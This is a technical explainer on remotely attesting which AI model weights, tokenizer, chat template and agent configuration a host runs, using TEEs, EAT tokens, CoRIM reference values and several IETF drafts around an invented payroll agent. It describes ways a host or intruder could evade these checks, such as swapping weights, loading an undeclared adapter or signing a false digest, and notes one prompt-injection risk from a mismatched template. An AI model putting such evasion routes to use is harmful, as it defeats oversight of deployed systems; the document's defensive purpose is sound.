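The matching procedure works only if the evidence already contains a digest of the payroll agent's weights, which a TEE does not supply automatically. When a confidential virtual machine starts, the processor measures the contents of its initial memory, which usually hold little more than firmware. The weights are loaded later from a disk or over the network, and the hardware does not measure them. Unless the host arranges for something to hash them, the evidence will contain no digest to compare with the developer's reference value.

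### Three routes from disk to evidence

The host can build the weights into an image that the machine measures at boot. It can have trusted code hash the weight files and record the digest in a hardware register. Or it can have the serving code hash them and report the digest in a signed token.

| | Boot image | Register and event log | Signed token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the hash | Whole image, including the weights | Weight files, usually one by one | Weight files, singly or combined |
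| Time of hashing | When the builder makes the image, with checks at boot and on each read | When the loader reads the files | Usually at load, though the token may be much newer |
| Who must hash honestly | Processor, firmware and kernel | Loader, and all code that ran before it | Serving code, for as long as it holds the signing key |
| Expected values the verifier needs | Image digest | Each file's digest, and those of the loader and earlier code | Model's digest, and that of the serving code |

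**Boot image.** A small model can go directly into the image that the machine loads into memory. A 140 GB model has to stay on a disk, but the image can still cover it through a hash tree. Linux's version, dm-verity, splits the disk into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one. It then packs 128 digests into a new block, hashes that, and repeats until one root hash remains. A 140 GB model takes about 34 million blocks, and its tree adds about 1.1 GB. The builder puts the root hash in the kernel's startup settings, which the boot measurement must cover. The kernel checks each block against the tree when the server reads it, so startup doesn't have to wait for the whole model to be hashed, and nobody can swap the file later unnoticed.

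The root hash depends on how the builder laid out the disk and on every other file there, so the model developer cannot predict it. The builder therefore has to act as reference value provider for the weights, and the payroll company has to trust the builder's account of what the image contains unless an auditor can rebuild the image. If the weights were on a separate disk with a reproducible layout, the developer could publish that disk's root hash.

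**Register and event log.** A loader inside the TEE hashes each file as it loads it and sends the digest to a register, which combines it with the register's current value, as in measured boot. The loader also records the file's name and digest in an event log. To check the log, the verifier starts from the register's known initial value, repeats each step and compares the result with the value in the signed hardware report. The two will differ if someone has removed, reordered or replaced an entry. A TPM signs one digest covering all the selected registers, so the verifier has to reconstruct every register before it can compare digests.

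The register accepts any digest it receives. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) notes that a TPM alone does not collect claims, and that the component feeding it is part of the attesting environment. A dishonest loader could record the developer's published digest and then load a cheaper model. The verifier therefore also needs to check the loader, which it can do only if earlier code measured the loader before starting it.

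Even an uncompromised loader can record a hash that doesn't match what it loads. If it hashes the file and then reads it again from a disk the host controls, the host can change the contents between the two reads. To prevent this, the loader has to hash the same bytes it keeps in memory.

Software cannot reset the register without a restart, so an intruder who later takes over the server cannot erase what the loader recorded. But if the host loads one model and later loads another, the log will list both, and the verifier cannot tell which one is producing the agent's responses. Under a cautious policy, the verifier would reject a log that lists more models than the agent needs.

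**Signed token.** The serving code can hash the weights itself, put the digest in a token, and sign the token with a key it created inside the TEE. The verifier then checks four things:

1. The chip maker's key signed the hardware report.
2. The report contains an approved measurement of the serving code.
3. The report also contains the public key that verifies the token.
4. The token's model digest matches a reference value.

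Without the third check, an operator could combine a token from one machine with a hardware report from another. Using a token is convenient because the model's digest is labeled as such and there is no log to replay. However, an intruder who controls the serving code after startup can use its key to sign the developer's digest, whichever model is running. A register would preserve the original entry, but the intruder could still load new weights without recording them.

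On all three routes, the digest covers the file as it was before the serving code processed it. The weights then move into GPU memory, and the GPU's report typically covers its firmware and settings but not the model.

### Measured components

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is the IETF's format for a signed set of claims. One of its standard claims holds measurements, and at first the only specified format for them was a CoSWID tag listing the files found on a machine. In *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component*, Frost, Fossati and colleagues (2026) explain that CoSWID does not suit measurements unrelated to a file system, such as those from early boot. They define a smaller format that covers anything from a CPU register to a file. The IETF published this format in July 2026 as RFC 10013, a Proposed Standard.

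A measured component for the first shard of the invented model could look like this:

```
{
  / id / 1: [ "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
              [ "1.0" ] ],
  / digested measurement / 2: [ 1, h'5b1e...' ]
}
```

The name and measurement are required, and the version is optional. The 1 before the digest means SHA-256, as in CoRIM. A component can have only one digest, but a token can contain many components, so the host could list all 36 files of the release, each as its own component. The format can also hold a component's actual bytes, which might suit a short settings file.

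Frost and colleagues say it is important for a component's name to stay the same across releases, so that others can track it. Model shard names can change between releases because they include the total number of shards. If the developer's next release has 40 shards, `model-00001-of-00030` becomes `model-00001-of-00040`. The RFC leaves naming conventions to each type of component and does not give one for weights.

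An optional "authorities" field identifies the keys that signed the component. A host could use it to report the model developer's key, separately from the key that signs the evidence. The token's profile has to define what the field means, and a verifier that doesn't recognize the profile must reject any token that uses it. Until there is an agreed profile for models, a host should leave the field out if other people's verifiers need to read its tokens.

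The RFC covers evidence only. Somebody still has to publish the expected digests in another format, such as CoRIM.

### The EAT profile for AI agents

Messous and colleagues propose thirteen new EAT claims for AI agents in an individual Internet-Draft, which no working group has adopted. Such drafts expire after six months unless the authors post a new revision, and the February 2026 revision expired on 27 August. The IETF's April 2026 list, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, includes CoRIM and the measured-component draft but no proposal for AI agents.

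The claims differ in how much the attester can check for itself:

| Claim | Contents | Can the attester measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-hash | Digest of the weights and architecture | Yes |
| model-arch-digest | Digest of the model's computational graph | Only if some file contains the graph |
| input-policy-digest | Digest of the rules on permitted inputs | Yes |
| ai-model-id | A unique name for the model | No, it copies the name |
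| allowed-apis | Addresses the agent may call | It can read them from the configuration |
| data-retention-policy | Text such as "none" or "24h" | No |
| training-data-id | Identifier of the training dataset | No |
| dp-epsilon | A measure of how far training protected individual records | No |

The draft describes its claims as measurable and cryptographically verifiable, which is fair for the digests. But a data retention policy of "none" is just a statement by whoever configured the agent, even if the attester signs it.

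The input policy covers the context in which an agent may operate, such as a geographical area, not the system prompt. Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools only as possible future additions, although they expect the TEE's launch measurement to include the agent's code and configuration. A launch measurement can cover settings the operator fixes before startup, but not a prompt the agent assembles for each session.

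An agent may use several models, so the draft describes each one in its own submodule, a set of claims nested inside the token. In one example, an orchestrating agent has submodules called "llm-core" and "tool-planner", each with its own model name and digest. The company could then apply different rules to the model that reads payroll records and the one that chooses tools.

#### File or memory?

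The draft recommends computing ai-model-hash from the serialized model file rather than from the tensors (arrays of numbers) in memory. This is sensible because the developer can publish a digest of the file but cannot predict how each host will store the tensors in memory. For example, one server may split a matrix across eight GPUs while another converts it to lower precision.

As with any digest of stored files, a match does not show whether those changes occurred. The recommendation is also a "SHOULD", which in IETF documents permits exceptions for good reason. An implementer could hash the tensors and still claim to follow the draft, and a verifier could not tell from the claim which method produced the digest.

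#### The missing canonical serialization

The draft also says that each digest covers the "canonical serialization" of the model, graph or policy. Canonical serialization uses a set of rules to turn the same content into the same bytes every time, but the draft does not define those rules.

The advice to hash the file works well enough for a model stored in a single file, but it helps much less with the hypothetical 70B release. The host could hash the 30 shards joined end to end, an archive of the whole folder, or a list of the individual digests, and each would give a different ai-model-hash for the same model. The claim is also supposed to cover the architecture, but the draft does not say whether this means adding the configuration file to the hashed data, and if so, where.

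The digest of the computational graph is even less certain. Some formats, such as ONNX, store the graph with the weights. A typical safetensors release has no graph, and the serving code builds the network from a configuration file that gives its dimensions. So two hosts with different serving code might describe the same calculation as different graphs.

The draft's hash algorithm numbers also need correcting. The draft takes them from the IETF's registry for COSE, where −16 means SHA-256. It uses −44 for SHA-384, but the registry assigns −44 to SHA-512 and −43 to SHA-384. Its full example also labels a 30-byte value as SHA-384, although SHA-384 digests are 48 bytes. A verifier that followed the registry would reject digests from an attester that used the draft's numbers.

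The draft tells verifiers to look up expected values in authoritative registries, such as a secure catalogue of models. It does not define the catalogue's format or say who should run it. A CoRIM could serve as such a catalogue, but only if its publisher and the attester had agreed on what to hash.

### The Attested Inference Receipt

Tsyrulnikov's Attested Inference Receipt (AIR) uses the signed-token route for each answer. When the model finishes a request, the serving code signs a record containing digests of the weights, the request, the response and the hardware report. The payroll company could keep these receipts and later show an auditor which model its provider recorded for a particular answer. AIR is also an individual draft, and its March 2026 revision expired on 13 September.

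AIR deals with the serialization problem more directly. An optional claim identifies one of three ways to compute the model digest:

- **sha256-single** is the digest of one weight file.
- **sha256-concat** is the digest of all the weight files joined together in alphabetical order of their names.
- **sha256-manifest** is the digest of a list containing each file's hash.

The first two are specific enough for someone with the files to repeat the calculation, but the third is not, because the draft does not define the layout of the list. Two programs could list the same 30 hashes with different spacing and get different digests. If the receipt doesn't name a method, the verifier can compare the digest with a known value but cannot tell how to reproduce it.

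A developer's existing file list may not help either. Suppose the developer has published digests d₁ to d₃₀ for the shards f₁ to f₃₀, and the receipt contains

H(f₁ ‖ f₂ ‖ … ‖ f₃₀)

Nobody can calculate this value from d₁ to d₃₀, so someone has to download all 140 GB, join the shards, hash the result and publish the hash as a separate reference value. Tsyrulnikov provides no format for that reference value.

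All three methods cover only the weights. The draft has no claim for the tokenizer, chat template or system prompt, and verifiers must reject a receipt with claims they do not recognise, so a host cannot add claims for them. The request digest covers the message as the serving code received it, so it includes any instructions the company sends with each request but not text the host adds afterwards.

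The receipt records when the inference finished. The draft does not specify when the serving code should hash the weights, so the digest may be much older. On AWS Nitro, even the receipt's time comes from the host's clock.

Receipts also contain a few of the hardware's own measurements. For Intel TDX, they can include the launch measurement and the first two of four runtime registers. If a loader has recorded the weights in one of the other two, the verifier must get the full hardware report to see the entry. It needs that report anyway, because the draft leaves it to each platform to check the report and to prove that the receipt's signing key belongs to the attested code.

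Tsyrulnikov reports that AIR ran successfully in February 2026 tests on AWS Nitro and on Google Cloud's TDX machines, including one with an H100 GPU. The same company wrote both the main verifier and a minimal second one, so these tests do not show that an independent team could build a compatible verifier from the text.

### Capability, PTV and AEP drafts

Three other individual drafts say less about how to measure a model.

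*Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposes claims about what an agent can do, including its planning methods, tools and language models. The agent's operator writes these claims as lists. The closest claim to a measurement is model_fingerprint, a "hash or identifier" of the model or its weights, so a verifier may receive only a name, such as "llama3-8b". The draft has a claim for endorsements but no format for expected fingerprints. It expired in December 2025.

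*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) suggests replacing the digest with a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The agent might prove that the hash of its configuration matches a value recorded at enrolment. This could suit a company that keeps its system prompt secret. A prototype took about 187 milliseconds to produce a proof and under 5 milliseconds to check one.

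PTV treats the evidence and the proof as unspecified bytes and leaves a detailed mapping to EAT for later. It defines an error code for an unapproved model hash, with the advice "Update approved model list", but no format for that list. The advice is right if the developer has released a new version, but an administrator who followed it without checking would also approve a substituted model. Damodaran states that PTV does not detect the replacement or fine-tuning of weights after enrolment, which is what the payroll company fears most. The draft expired on 7 October 2026.

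Sokolov's draft, current until March 2027, describes signed records of an agent's actions, called action evidence packages (AEPs). Each AEP contains digests of the action, its outcome and the authority for it, plus a link to the hardware evidence, but no claim for the model. Sokolov says that attesting a specific model requires someone to measure it into the hardware evidence, which again means using the boot image or the register.

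This draft uses CoRIM. In a test with a software TPM, Sokolov extended a register with the digest of an action's outcome and gave the open-source verifier Veraison a CoRIM with the expected combined value. Veraison approved the matching evidence and rejected a different outcome and a report with one altered byte. But Veraison's TPM code did not compare the nonce, so it could also have approved an old report.

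Every new action produces a new register value, so nobody could publish all the expected values in advance. Sokolov recommends publishing the approved state before the action and having the verifier replay the log from there. The same approach would work for a server that loads different models. The host would publish the state just before loading, and the model developers would publish the digests that may follow.

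| Format | Status in December 2026 | What it records about the model | Matching reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured component | Proposed Standard (RFC 10013) | Name, version, and a digest or raw value | Left to other formats |
| EAT profile for AI agents | Individual draft, expired | Digests of model and graph | Left to external registries |
| AIR | Individual draft, expired | One digest of the weights | Left open |
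| Capability attestation | Individual draft, expired | A hash or a name | Left open |
| PTV | Individual draft, expired | Unspecified evidence or proof | Left open |
| AEP composition | Individual draft, current | Nothing directly | Left to formats such as CoRIM |

### Translating evidence into CoRIM's terms

A verifier cannot compare any of these tokens with a CoRIM until it has converted them into environments, elements and values. D'Amato, Draper and Smith (2025), in *Evidence Transformations*, specify the conversion for three kinds of evidence. One is DICE, which puts measurements of each boot layer into certificates. Another is SPDM, a protocol for requesting measurements from parts such as network cards. The third, concise evidence, comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, and borrows its structures from CoMID. This makes it the easiest to convert:

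1. Create a record and mark it as evidence.
2. Copy the environment.
3. Copy each measurement key to the element's identifier, and the measured values to its claims.
4. Add the signer's key as the authority, together with the keys that certified it.
5. Copy the profile, if there is one.

Including the higher keys in step 4 lets an endorser accept evidence from any machine under a particular manufacturer's certificate without listing each machine's key.

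D'Amato and colleagues cover an EAT only if its measurements claim contains concise evidence. They give no rule for measured components, ai-model-hash or AIR's model_hash. A profile could easily convert most of a measured component by using its name as the element's identifier and copying its version and digest. But a measured component has no field for the environment, so the profile would have to take the vendor and model from elsewhere in the token.

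The draft's conversion of DICE flags also appears to contain a dangerous mistake. It correctly reverses flags with negative names, such as "notSecure", but it also reverses "debug" and "recovery", whose names are positive. A verifier that followed the instructions would therefore record a device in debug mode as not in debug mode. On some hardware, debug access lets the operator read protected memory.

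Unlike the AI drafts, this one belongs to the RATS working group, but its October 2025 revision expired on 20 April 2026.

### When the two sides use different names

Suppose the payroll company's host loads the correct first shard and hashes it correctly. The developer and the host chose their names separately, and the host took its algorithm number from the EAT profile for AI agents:

| | Developer's CoRIM | Converted evidence |
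|---|---|---|
| Vendor | models.example | hosting.example |
| Model | example-70b-instruct | inference-server |
| Element | model-00001-of-00030.safetensors | /srv/llm/model-00001-of-00030.safetensors |
| Algorithm | 1 | −16 |
| Digest | 5b1e… | 5b1e… |

The digests agree, but any one of the four differences would prevent a match. A converter could replace −16 with 1, since both mean SHA-256, but it cannot safely treat two different environments as the same.

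The verifier adds no confirmation from the developer, just as when the host has loaded the wrong model. A strict policy then refuses a healthy server, and the company cannot tell why.

The quick fixes weaken the check. If the company ignores names and accepts any digest the developer has ever published, an older or smaller model from the same developer will pass. If the host publishes a second CoRIM using its own names, the digests will match, but the confirmation will come from the host instead of the developer. It would be safer for the attester to use the names in the developer's signed file list. The host gains little by lying about a name, because the file must still have the digest that the developer published under that name.

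Keys can fail to match for similar reasons. D'Amato and colleagues leave the format of the signer's key in concise evidence to "a profile or other arrangement". If the evidence contains the full public key and a CoRIM contains a digest of the same key, the verifier's byte-by-byte comparison will fail.

Using the same name for two different things is more dangerous, because it can let a bad configuration pass. Suppose the company has approved a large model for checking payroll records and a small one for choosing tools. The token reports them in separate submodules, "llm-core" and "tool-planner", but the converter calls both elements "model". The host could then swap the two models to save money, and both approved digests would still appear in the evidence and match.

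Keeping the submodule names solves only part of this problem. The models' developers can't include each model's position in their reference values because they don't know where it will sit in someone else's agent. The agent builder knows this and could write a conditional endorsement that applies only if the large model's digest appears under "llm-core" and the small model's under "tool-planner".

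## Weights and tokenizers in CoRIM: a worked example

Suppose the developer of the invented 70-billion-parameter model and the payroll company's host have agreed to use the file names in the developer's release. The developer can now publish reference values for its 30 weight shards, its tokenizer and its chat template. It still has to decide how to group the files and list the versions it approves. Those decisions affect which changes a verifier will detect.

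### A CoMID for the model

The developer, model and shortened digests in the CoMID below are made up, but its structure follows revision 12 of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues.

```
/ concise-mid-tag / {
  / tag-identity / 1: {
    / tag-id / 0:
      "models.example/comid/example-70b-instruct-1.0",
    / tag-version / 1: 0 },
  / entities / 2: [ {
    / entity-name / 0: "Example Models",
    / role: tag-creator and creator / 2: [0, 1] } ],
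  / triples / 4: {
    / reference-triples / 0: [
      [ / weights /
        { / class / 0: {
            / vendor / 1: "models.example",
            / model / 2: "example-70b-instruct/weights" } },
        [ { / mkey / 0: "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors",
            / mval / 1: {
              / digests / 2: [[1, h'5b1e...']] } }
          / and 29 more shards / ] ],
      [ / tokenizer /
        { 0: { 1: "models.example",
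               2: "example-70b-instruct/tokenizer" } },
        [ { 0: "tokenizer.json",
            1: { 2: [[1, h'a2c9...']] } } ] ],
      [ / chat template /
        { 0: { 1: "models.example",
               2: "example-70b-instruct/chat-template" } },
        [ { 0: "chat_template.jinja",
            1: { 2: [[1, h'e95d...']] } } ] ]
    ]
  }
}
```

Each shard takes 76 bytes in the CoMID: 34 for its name, 34 for its digest and 8 for the structure around them. All 30 take 2,280 bytes, and the whole CoMID takes about 2.6 kB before signing. The host's evidence is about as large, since a shard without a version number takes 80 bytes of the token in the measured-component format of Frost and colleagues, or 2.4 kB for all 30.

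A real CoMID should also cover the model's configuration file, which this one leaves out to save space. Changing a number in that file can alter the model's answers even if every shard matches.

### Why the example has three environments

The developer could have put all 32 files in one environment, since they belong to one model, but this has a drawback when something changes. The table shows which files the verifier would confirm under the developer's authority if the host edited only the chat template.

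| Layout | Weights | Tokenizer | Edited template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, one record with 32 files | No | No | No |
| One environment, three records | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the verifier copies whole element lists |
| Three environments, one record each | Yes | Yes | No |

With a single record, one wrong digest prevents the whole record from matching. The company learns that something is wrong, but the verifier's set of confirmed claims doesn't show that the weights are still the developer's.

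Putting three records in one environment is more dangerous because the record for the weights still matches even after the template is edited. A verifier that copies whole element lists would attribute the edited template to the developer.

Separate environments avoid both problems, provided the converted evidence puts each file in the same environment as the CoMID does.

### Three ways to encode the shards

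The example gives each shard its own measured element. The developer could instead publish one digest over a list of the shards' digests, or put those digests in an integrity-registers map.

**One digest over a list.** The developer first writes a text file with one line per shard. If dᵢ is the digest of shard i, its line is

ℓᵢ = hex(dᵢ) ‖ two spaces ‖ nameᵢ ‖ line break

and the published value is

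D = H(ℓ₁ ‖ ℓ₂ ‖ … ‖ ℓ₃₀)

with the lines in order of file name. The list is 2,970 bytes long, but the CoMID needs only D:

```
{ 0: "weights", 1: { 2: [[1, h'7d40...']] } }
```

This takes 50 bytes regardless of the number of shards. Anyone with the developer's file list can compute D without downloading the weights, but the host's software has to use exactly the same layout.

The example uses **one element per file**, which takes 2,280 bytes to encode. The host must report all 30 shards under the agreed names, in the same environment and signed with the same key.

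**Integrity registers.** An integrity-registers map is a single measurement that contains many named digests:

```
{ 0: "weights",
  1: { / integrity-registers / 14: {
    "model-00001-of-00030.safetensors": [[1, h'5b1e...']],
    / and 29 more shards / } } }
```

Each shard takes 71 bytes here, and the complete measurement takes 2,145. Replacing the file names with the numbers 1 to 30 would reduce it to about 1.2 kB and the one-element-per-file version to 1.3 kB, so the registers save little space. Birkholz and colleagues treat the number 5 and the text "5" as different registers, so the host has to use the same type as the developer.

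| | Digest over a list | One element per file | Integrity registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size for 30 shards | 50 bytes | 2,280 bytes | 2,145 bytes |
| What the host must report | One digest of a list in the agreed layout | 30 named elements | One element containing 30 named registers |
| What a mismatch reveals | A shard, a name or the layout differs | Which shard differs | Which shard differs |
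| Effect of an extra file | Changes the digest, if the host lists every file it loads | None | None |

The row on mismatches assumes that someone examines the evidence after the match fails. In each encoding, the verifier matches all 30 shards as a unit, so if one is wrong, it adds no confirmation for any of them. If the evidence contains separate digests, an administrator can compare them with the CoMID to find the altered shard. If it contains only D, the administrator also needs the host's list. The host can send that list unsigned, because the verifier can hash it and check that the result matches the signed D.

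The encodings are incompatible with one another, even though the per-file and register versions contain the same digests. A verifier compares a value only with a value in the same field, so it will not match digests in field 2 with registers in field 14. It also cannot derive 30 separate digests from a single one. Evidence that follows the agent profile by Messous has one hash per model, so it could match only the list encoding, and only if both sides computed the hash the same way.

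The developer can publish the per-file digests and D as two separate records, which adds about 100 bytes. A host that reports either form will then match. If one record held both, the evidence would have to contain both to match.

For most models, one element per file is the best main encoding. The few kilobytes it adds are negligible next to 140 GB of weights, and the separate digests help the company find out what went wrong. D is more useful in statements that mention the weights many times.

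#### Actual hardware registers

Integrity registers were designed for chips such as a TPM, which combines many measurements in each register. If the host's loader records all 30 shards in one register, the final value depends on the order in which the loader reads them. The developer can predict this value if the order is fixed, the starting value is known and nothing else goes into the register.

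A loader that reads several shards at once may finish them in a different order each time. Thirty shards have 30! possible orders, about 2.7 × 10³², and each gives a different final value, so the developer cannot list them all. Instead, the verifier has to replay the event log and convert its entries into separate elements, which it can then compare with the per-file digests in the CoMID.

The draft lets a CoMID describe only some of a machine's registers, so the developer doesn't need to know what the firmware recorded in the others.

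### Listing more than one approved version

If the developer fixes a mistake in the chat template, it may want to keep approving the old version until hosts have upgraded. The developer then needs a separate reference values triple for each version, as with two builds of the serving code, because a digests field describes one file and can hold only one digest per algorithm.

The rule for integrity registers seems to offer a shortcut. Birkholz and colleagues say that if a register has several digests, the acceptable states are their "cross-product". In their example, one register has a single digest and another has two, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 acceptable states. In general, if register i has aᵢ digests, the number of states is

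a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

The two digests in the draft's example use different algorithms, and registers follow the same one-digest-per-algorithm rule as the ordinary digests field. The cross-product therefore covers different ways of hashing the same files. It does not permit two template versions in one register, although a developer could easily read it that way. If the developer gave SHA-256 and SHA-384 digests for all 30 shards, the map would have 2³⁰ states, about a billion, all describing the same weights.

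The developer could try to get around the rule by listing the old template's SHA-256 digest and the new template's SHA-384 digest. A host that reported a digest for only one algorithm might match. A host that reported both would fail with either template, because one digest would not match.

#### Sets of digests

CoRIM does have a way to list alternatives compactly, but it requires a profile. Field 19 holds a string of bytes, and a reference value can give a set of acceptable strings. A profile could define this field, for a chat template, as the file's SHA-256 digest:

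```
{ 0: "chat_template.jinja",
  1: { / bytes / 19: 566([ h'e95d...', h'04ab...' ]) } }
```

The number 566 marks a set, and the evidence must equal one of its members. With five templates, the complete record would take 257 bytes, compared with 600 for five separate records. This approach is less compatible, because a verifier that doesn't know the profile will reject the whole CoRIM, and evidence conversion has to put the digest in field 19 instead of field 2. The value also no longer includes its hash algorithm, so the profile must specify one.

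Sets are a poor choice for individual shards. Suppose the developer has released four versions of the weights, each with the same 30 shard names. If every shard has a set of four acceptable digests, a host could mix shards from different versions. The reference values would permit 4³⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁸, when only four are real releases. Publishing each shard in its own record has the same effect. The developer should keep the 30 digests of each version together in one record, as in the example.

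### Counting the combinations

The same problem arises between the parts of a model. Suppose the developer supports four versions of the weights, three tokenizers and five chat templates. With a separate record for each, it needs

4 + 3 + 5 = 12

reference values. The verifier checks the parts independently, so these 12 records permit

4 × 3 × 5 = 60

combinations. If each version of the weights works with one tokenizer and two templates, only eight of the 60 are correct.

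A wrong combination can cause harm even if the developer made every file in it. The tokenizer converts text into numbers, and the weights determine how the model interprets them. If the tokenizer used a different numbering, the model would usually produce obvious nonsense. A mismatched template might be harder to spot. An old template might not mark the results of tool calls in the format the new weights were trained on, and the payroll agent could then mistake a sentence in an employee's record for an instruction.

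To exclude wrong pairings, the developer has to make statements about whole combinations. Conditional endorsements can do this, and every CoRIM verifier must support them. In the next example, `weights-env`, `tokenizer-env` and `template-env` stand for the three environments in the CoMID above:

```
/ conditional-endorsement-triples / 10: [
  [ [ / if all of these match /
      [ weights-env,
        [ { 0: "weights",
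            1: { 2: [[1, h'7d40...']] } } ] ],
      [ tokenizer-env,
        [ { 0: "tokenizer.json",
            1: { 2: [[1, h'a2c9...']] } } ] ],
      [ template-env,
        [ { 0: "chat_template.jinja",
            1: { 2: [[1, h'e95d...']] } } ] ] ],
    [ / then add this claim /
      [ weights-env,
        [ { 0: "tested-set",
            1: { / name / 11: "set-07" } } ] ] ] ]
]
```

The condition for the weights uses D, the digest over the file list, so the host has to report D as well as the separate shards. The company's policy must require a "tested-set" claim under the developer's authority, because otherwise the host could put that claim in its own evidence.

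| | Separate reference values | Whole combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Statements needed | 12 | Up to 60; 8 in this case |
| Combinations accepted | All 60 | Only those listed |
| Size with every shard's digest | About 10 kB | Up to about 159 kB |
| Size with D for the weights | About 1.3 kB | Up to about 25 kB |
| Added by a new template | 1 statement | Up to 12 statements |
| Added by a new version of the weights | 1 statement | Up to 15 statements |

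Even 159 kB is small for a server. The greater burden is testing the combinations and keeping the statements up to date. A developer that finds a flaw in one template would have to withdraw only one reference value but as many as 12 combination statements.

The developer can sometimes save work by endorsing pairs. If a template's suitability depends only on the tokenizer, the developer could endorse each correct pair of weights and tokenizer, and each correct pair of tokenizer and template. There are at most 12 pairs of the first kind and 15 of the second, so the developer would need at most 27 statements instead of 60. The company's policy would have to require one endorsement of each kind. This doesn't work if a problem appears only when three particular files are used together.

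For now, repeating D in the combination statements is safer than giving each version of the weights a short name. With short names, one conditional endorsement would add the name "weights-1.2" if all 30 digests matched, and the combination statements would refer to that name instead of repeating D. But an endorsement's conditions can match the host's own evidence, and a host can report any name. The developer would need to restrict the condition to names added under its own authority, and revision 12's pseudocode omits that restriction when it converts conditional endorsements.

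Separate reference values are still useful alongside these statements because they let the company tell a bad pairing from an altered file. If the host pairs the correct weights with the wrong template, no combination will match, but each file will still match its own reference value, which shows that it is genuine.

### Compressed and converted copies

A quantized copy (with the weights stored at lower precision) or a copy in another file format has a digest unrelated to the original's, so each copy needs its own reference value. If the developer offers each of its four versions at three levels of precision and in two file formats, it has 24 sets of weights instead of four. With three tokenizers and five templates, it would need 32 statements if each covered a single component, or up to 360 if each covered a whole combination.

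Some formats, such as GGUF, which is popular for running models on personal computers, usually store the tokenizer and chat template in the same file as the weights. The developer then cannot approve the parts separately, and correcting one line of the template changes the digest of the whole file. However, a host cannot change the stored template without causing a mismatch.

### An adapter nobody declared

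Suppose the payroll company's contract specifies the base model without any adapter. The host loads the 30 correct shards and then adds a small adapter that makes the agent less careful with personal data. Whether the company notices depends on how the adapter appears in the evidence.

| What the host does | Result of matching | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Merges the adapter into the shards | The weights don't match | The missing confirmation |
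| Reports the adapter in its own environment | The weights match; the adapter is unconfirmed | A policy that refuses unconfirmed elements |
| Reports the adapter as a 31st element beside the shards | The weights match | A policy with a fixed list of permitted elements |
| Loads the adapter without reporting it | The weights match | Trusted serving code that reports or refuses adapters |

The case of the 31st element follows from the rule that verifiers ignore elements a reference value doesn't mention. Let R be the set of element names in the developer's record, and E the set of names in the evidence for the same environment. A match requires every name in R to appear in E, with the right digest:

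R ⊆ E

It doesn't prevent E from containing more. The company's policy has to add the opposite condition, E ⊆ R, so that the two sets are equal:

```
for each environment in the evidence:
    if the policy does not list this environment:
        refuse
    if its element names are not exactly the permitted names:
        refuse
```

The policy should check the evidence itself, because a verifier that copies whole element lists would record the adapter as confirmed by the developer.

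If the company did want an adapter, the fine-tuner could publish a reference value for it in a separate environment. The company would add that environment to its list and require the fine-tuner's confirmation.

A digest over a file list can also expose the extra element. If the host's software lists every file it loads as part of the model, the adapter adds a line and changes D. If the software lists only files whose names start with "model-", D stays the same. The company therefore needs to know how the software chooses the files and how it lays out the list.

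None of these checks helps if the host leaves the adapter out of the evidence, because the evidence is then identical to that of an honest server. The company has to rely on the serving code, whose digest must match a version that someone has examined and found either to report every adapter it loads or to load none. Some serving programs can also load an adapter while running, after the host has produced its evidence, so the examined version must either disable that feature or produce new evidence after each change.

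The developer can make silence count against the host by requiring an explicit statement that no adapters are loaded:

```
{ 0: "adapter-count", 1: { / integer / 17: 0 } }
```

This element takes 20 bytes. If the developer adds it to the record for the weights, evidence will not match if its count is one or missing. A profile has to define what the count measures. The host must also report the count as an integer, because CoRIM treats 0 and 0.0 as different values. The count is only as reliable as the code that produces it, but an auditor reading that code knows what to look for.

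### After everything matches

Suppose the evidence matches all three records in the CoMID, contains no extra elements and includes the developer's claim that it tested the combination. If the company trusts the measuring code, it has good reason to believe that the host's attesting environment measured the 32 files the developer published.

The match doesn't show that the server used those files to check a particular payroll record. The serving code could load the approved model, hash it correctly and then pass the company's requests to a cheaper model on another machine, and the weights would still match their reference values. To rule this out, the company needs a reference value for the serving code and an assessment of where that code sends requests.

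A match also doesn't show how the model behaves. If the developer's release tends to reveal salaries when an employee's record contains a certain phrase, every genuine copy will have that fault and the correct digests. Even after someone discovers the fault, those copies will keep matching until the developer withdraws the reference value or the company changes its policy.

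## Agent configuration in CoRIM

Matching weights don't show the agent's configuration, which consists of its system prompt, tools, permissions and generation settings. CoRIM can accommodate these to some extent, since Birkholz and colleagues list configuration files, along with firmware and fuses, among the things a machine can measure.

*Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols* (Mihalcea, Sardar et al., 2026) observes that an agent's model choice, enabled tools and prompt template can change while the software image stays the same, and that they usually change more often than the platform. A reference value for the serving code therefore doesn't establish what the agent may currently do.

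### A small agent in CoRIM

Suppose an agent builder supplies the payroll agent with a system prompt, a temperature of 0.2 and three tools: `read_payroll`, `flag_error` and `tax_lookup`. Another company answers the tax look-ups on its own server and charges for each one, so the builder sets a spending limit of $50 a day. One byte of settings holds the agent's permissions. The builder's reference values could look like this, with invented names and digests:

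```
/ reference-triples / 0: [
  [ { / class / 0: {
        / vendor / 1: "builder.example",
        / model / 2: "payroll-agent/prompt" } },
    [ { / mkey / 0: "system-prompt",
        / mval / 1: {
          / digests / 2: [[1, h'c61f...']] } } ] ],
  [ { 0: { 1: "builder.example",
           2: "payroll-agent/settings" } },
    [ { 0: "tool-definitions",
        1: { / version / 0: { 0: "2.1" },
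             / digests / 2: [[1, h'08ab...']] } },
      { 0: "tax-server",
        1: { / name / 11: "https://api.tax.example/v2" } },
      { 0: "daily-limit-cents",
        1: { / int-range / 15: 564([1, 5000]) } },
      { 0: "temperature",
        1: { / float / 20: 565([0.0, 0.25]) } },
      { 0: "permissions",
        1: { / raw-value / 4: 563([h'03', h'0f']) } },
      { 0: "runtime",
        1: { / flags / 3: {
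          / is-debug / 3: false,
          / is-runtime-updatable / 10: false } } } ] ]
]
```

The base format handles some of these parts much better than others:

| What the builder wants to state | Closest type | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Integer range | Good, once both sides agree on the unit |
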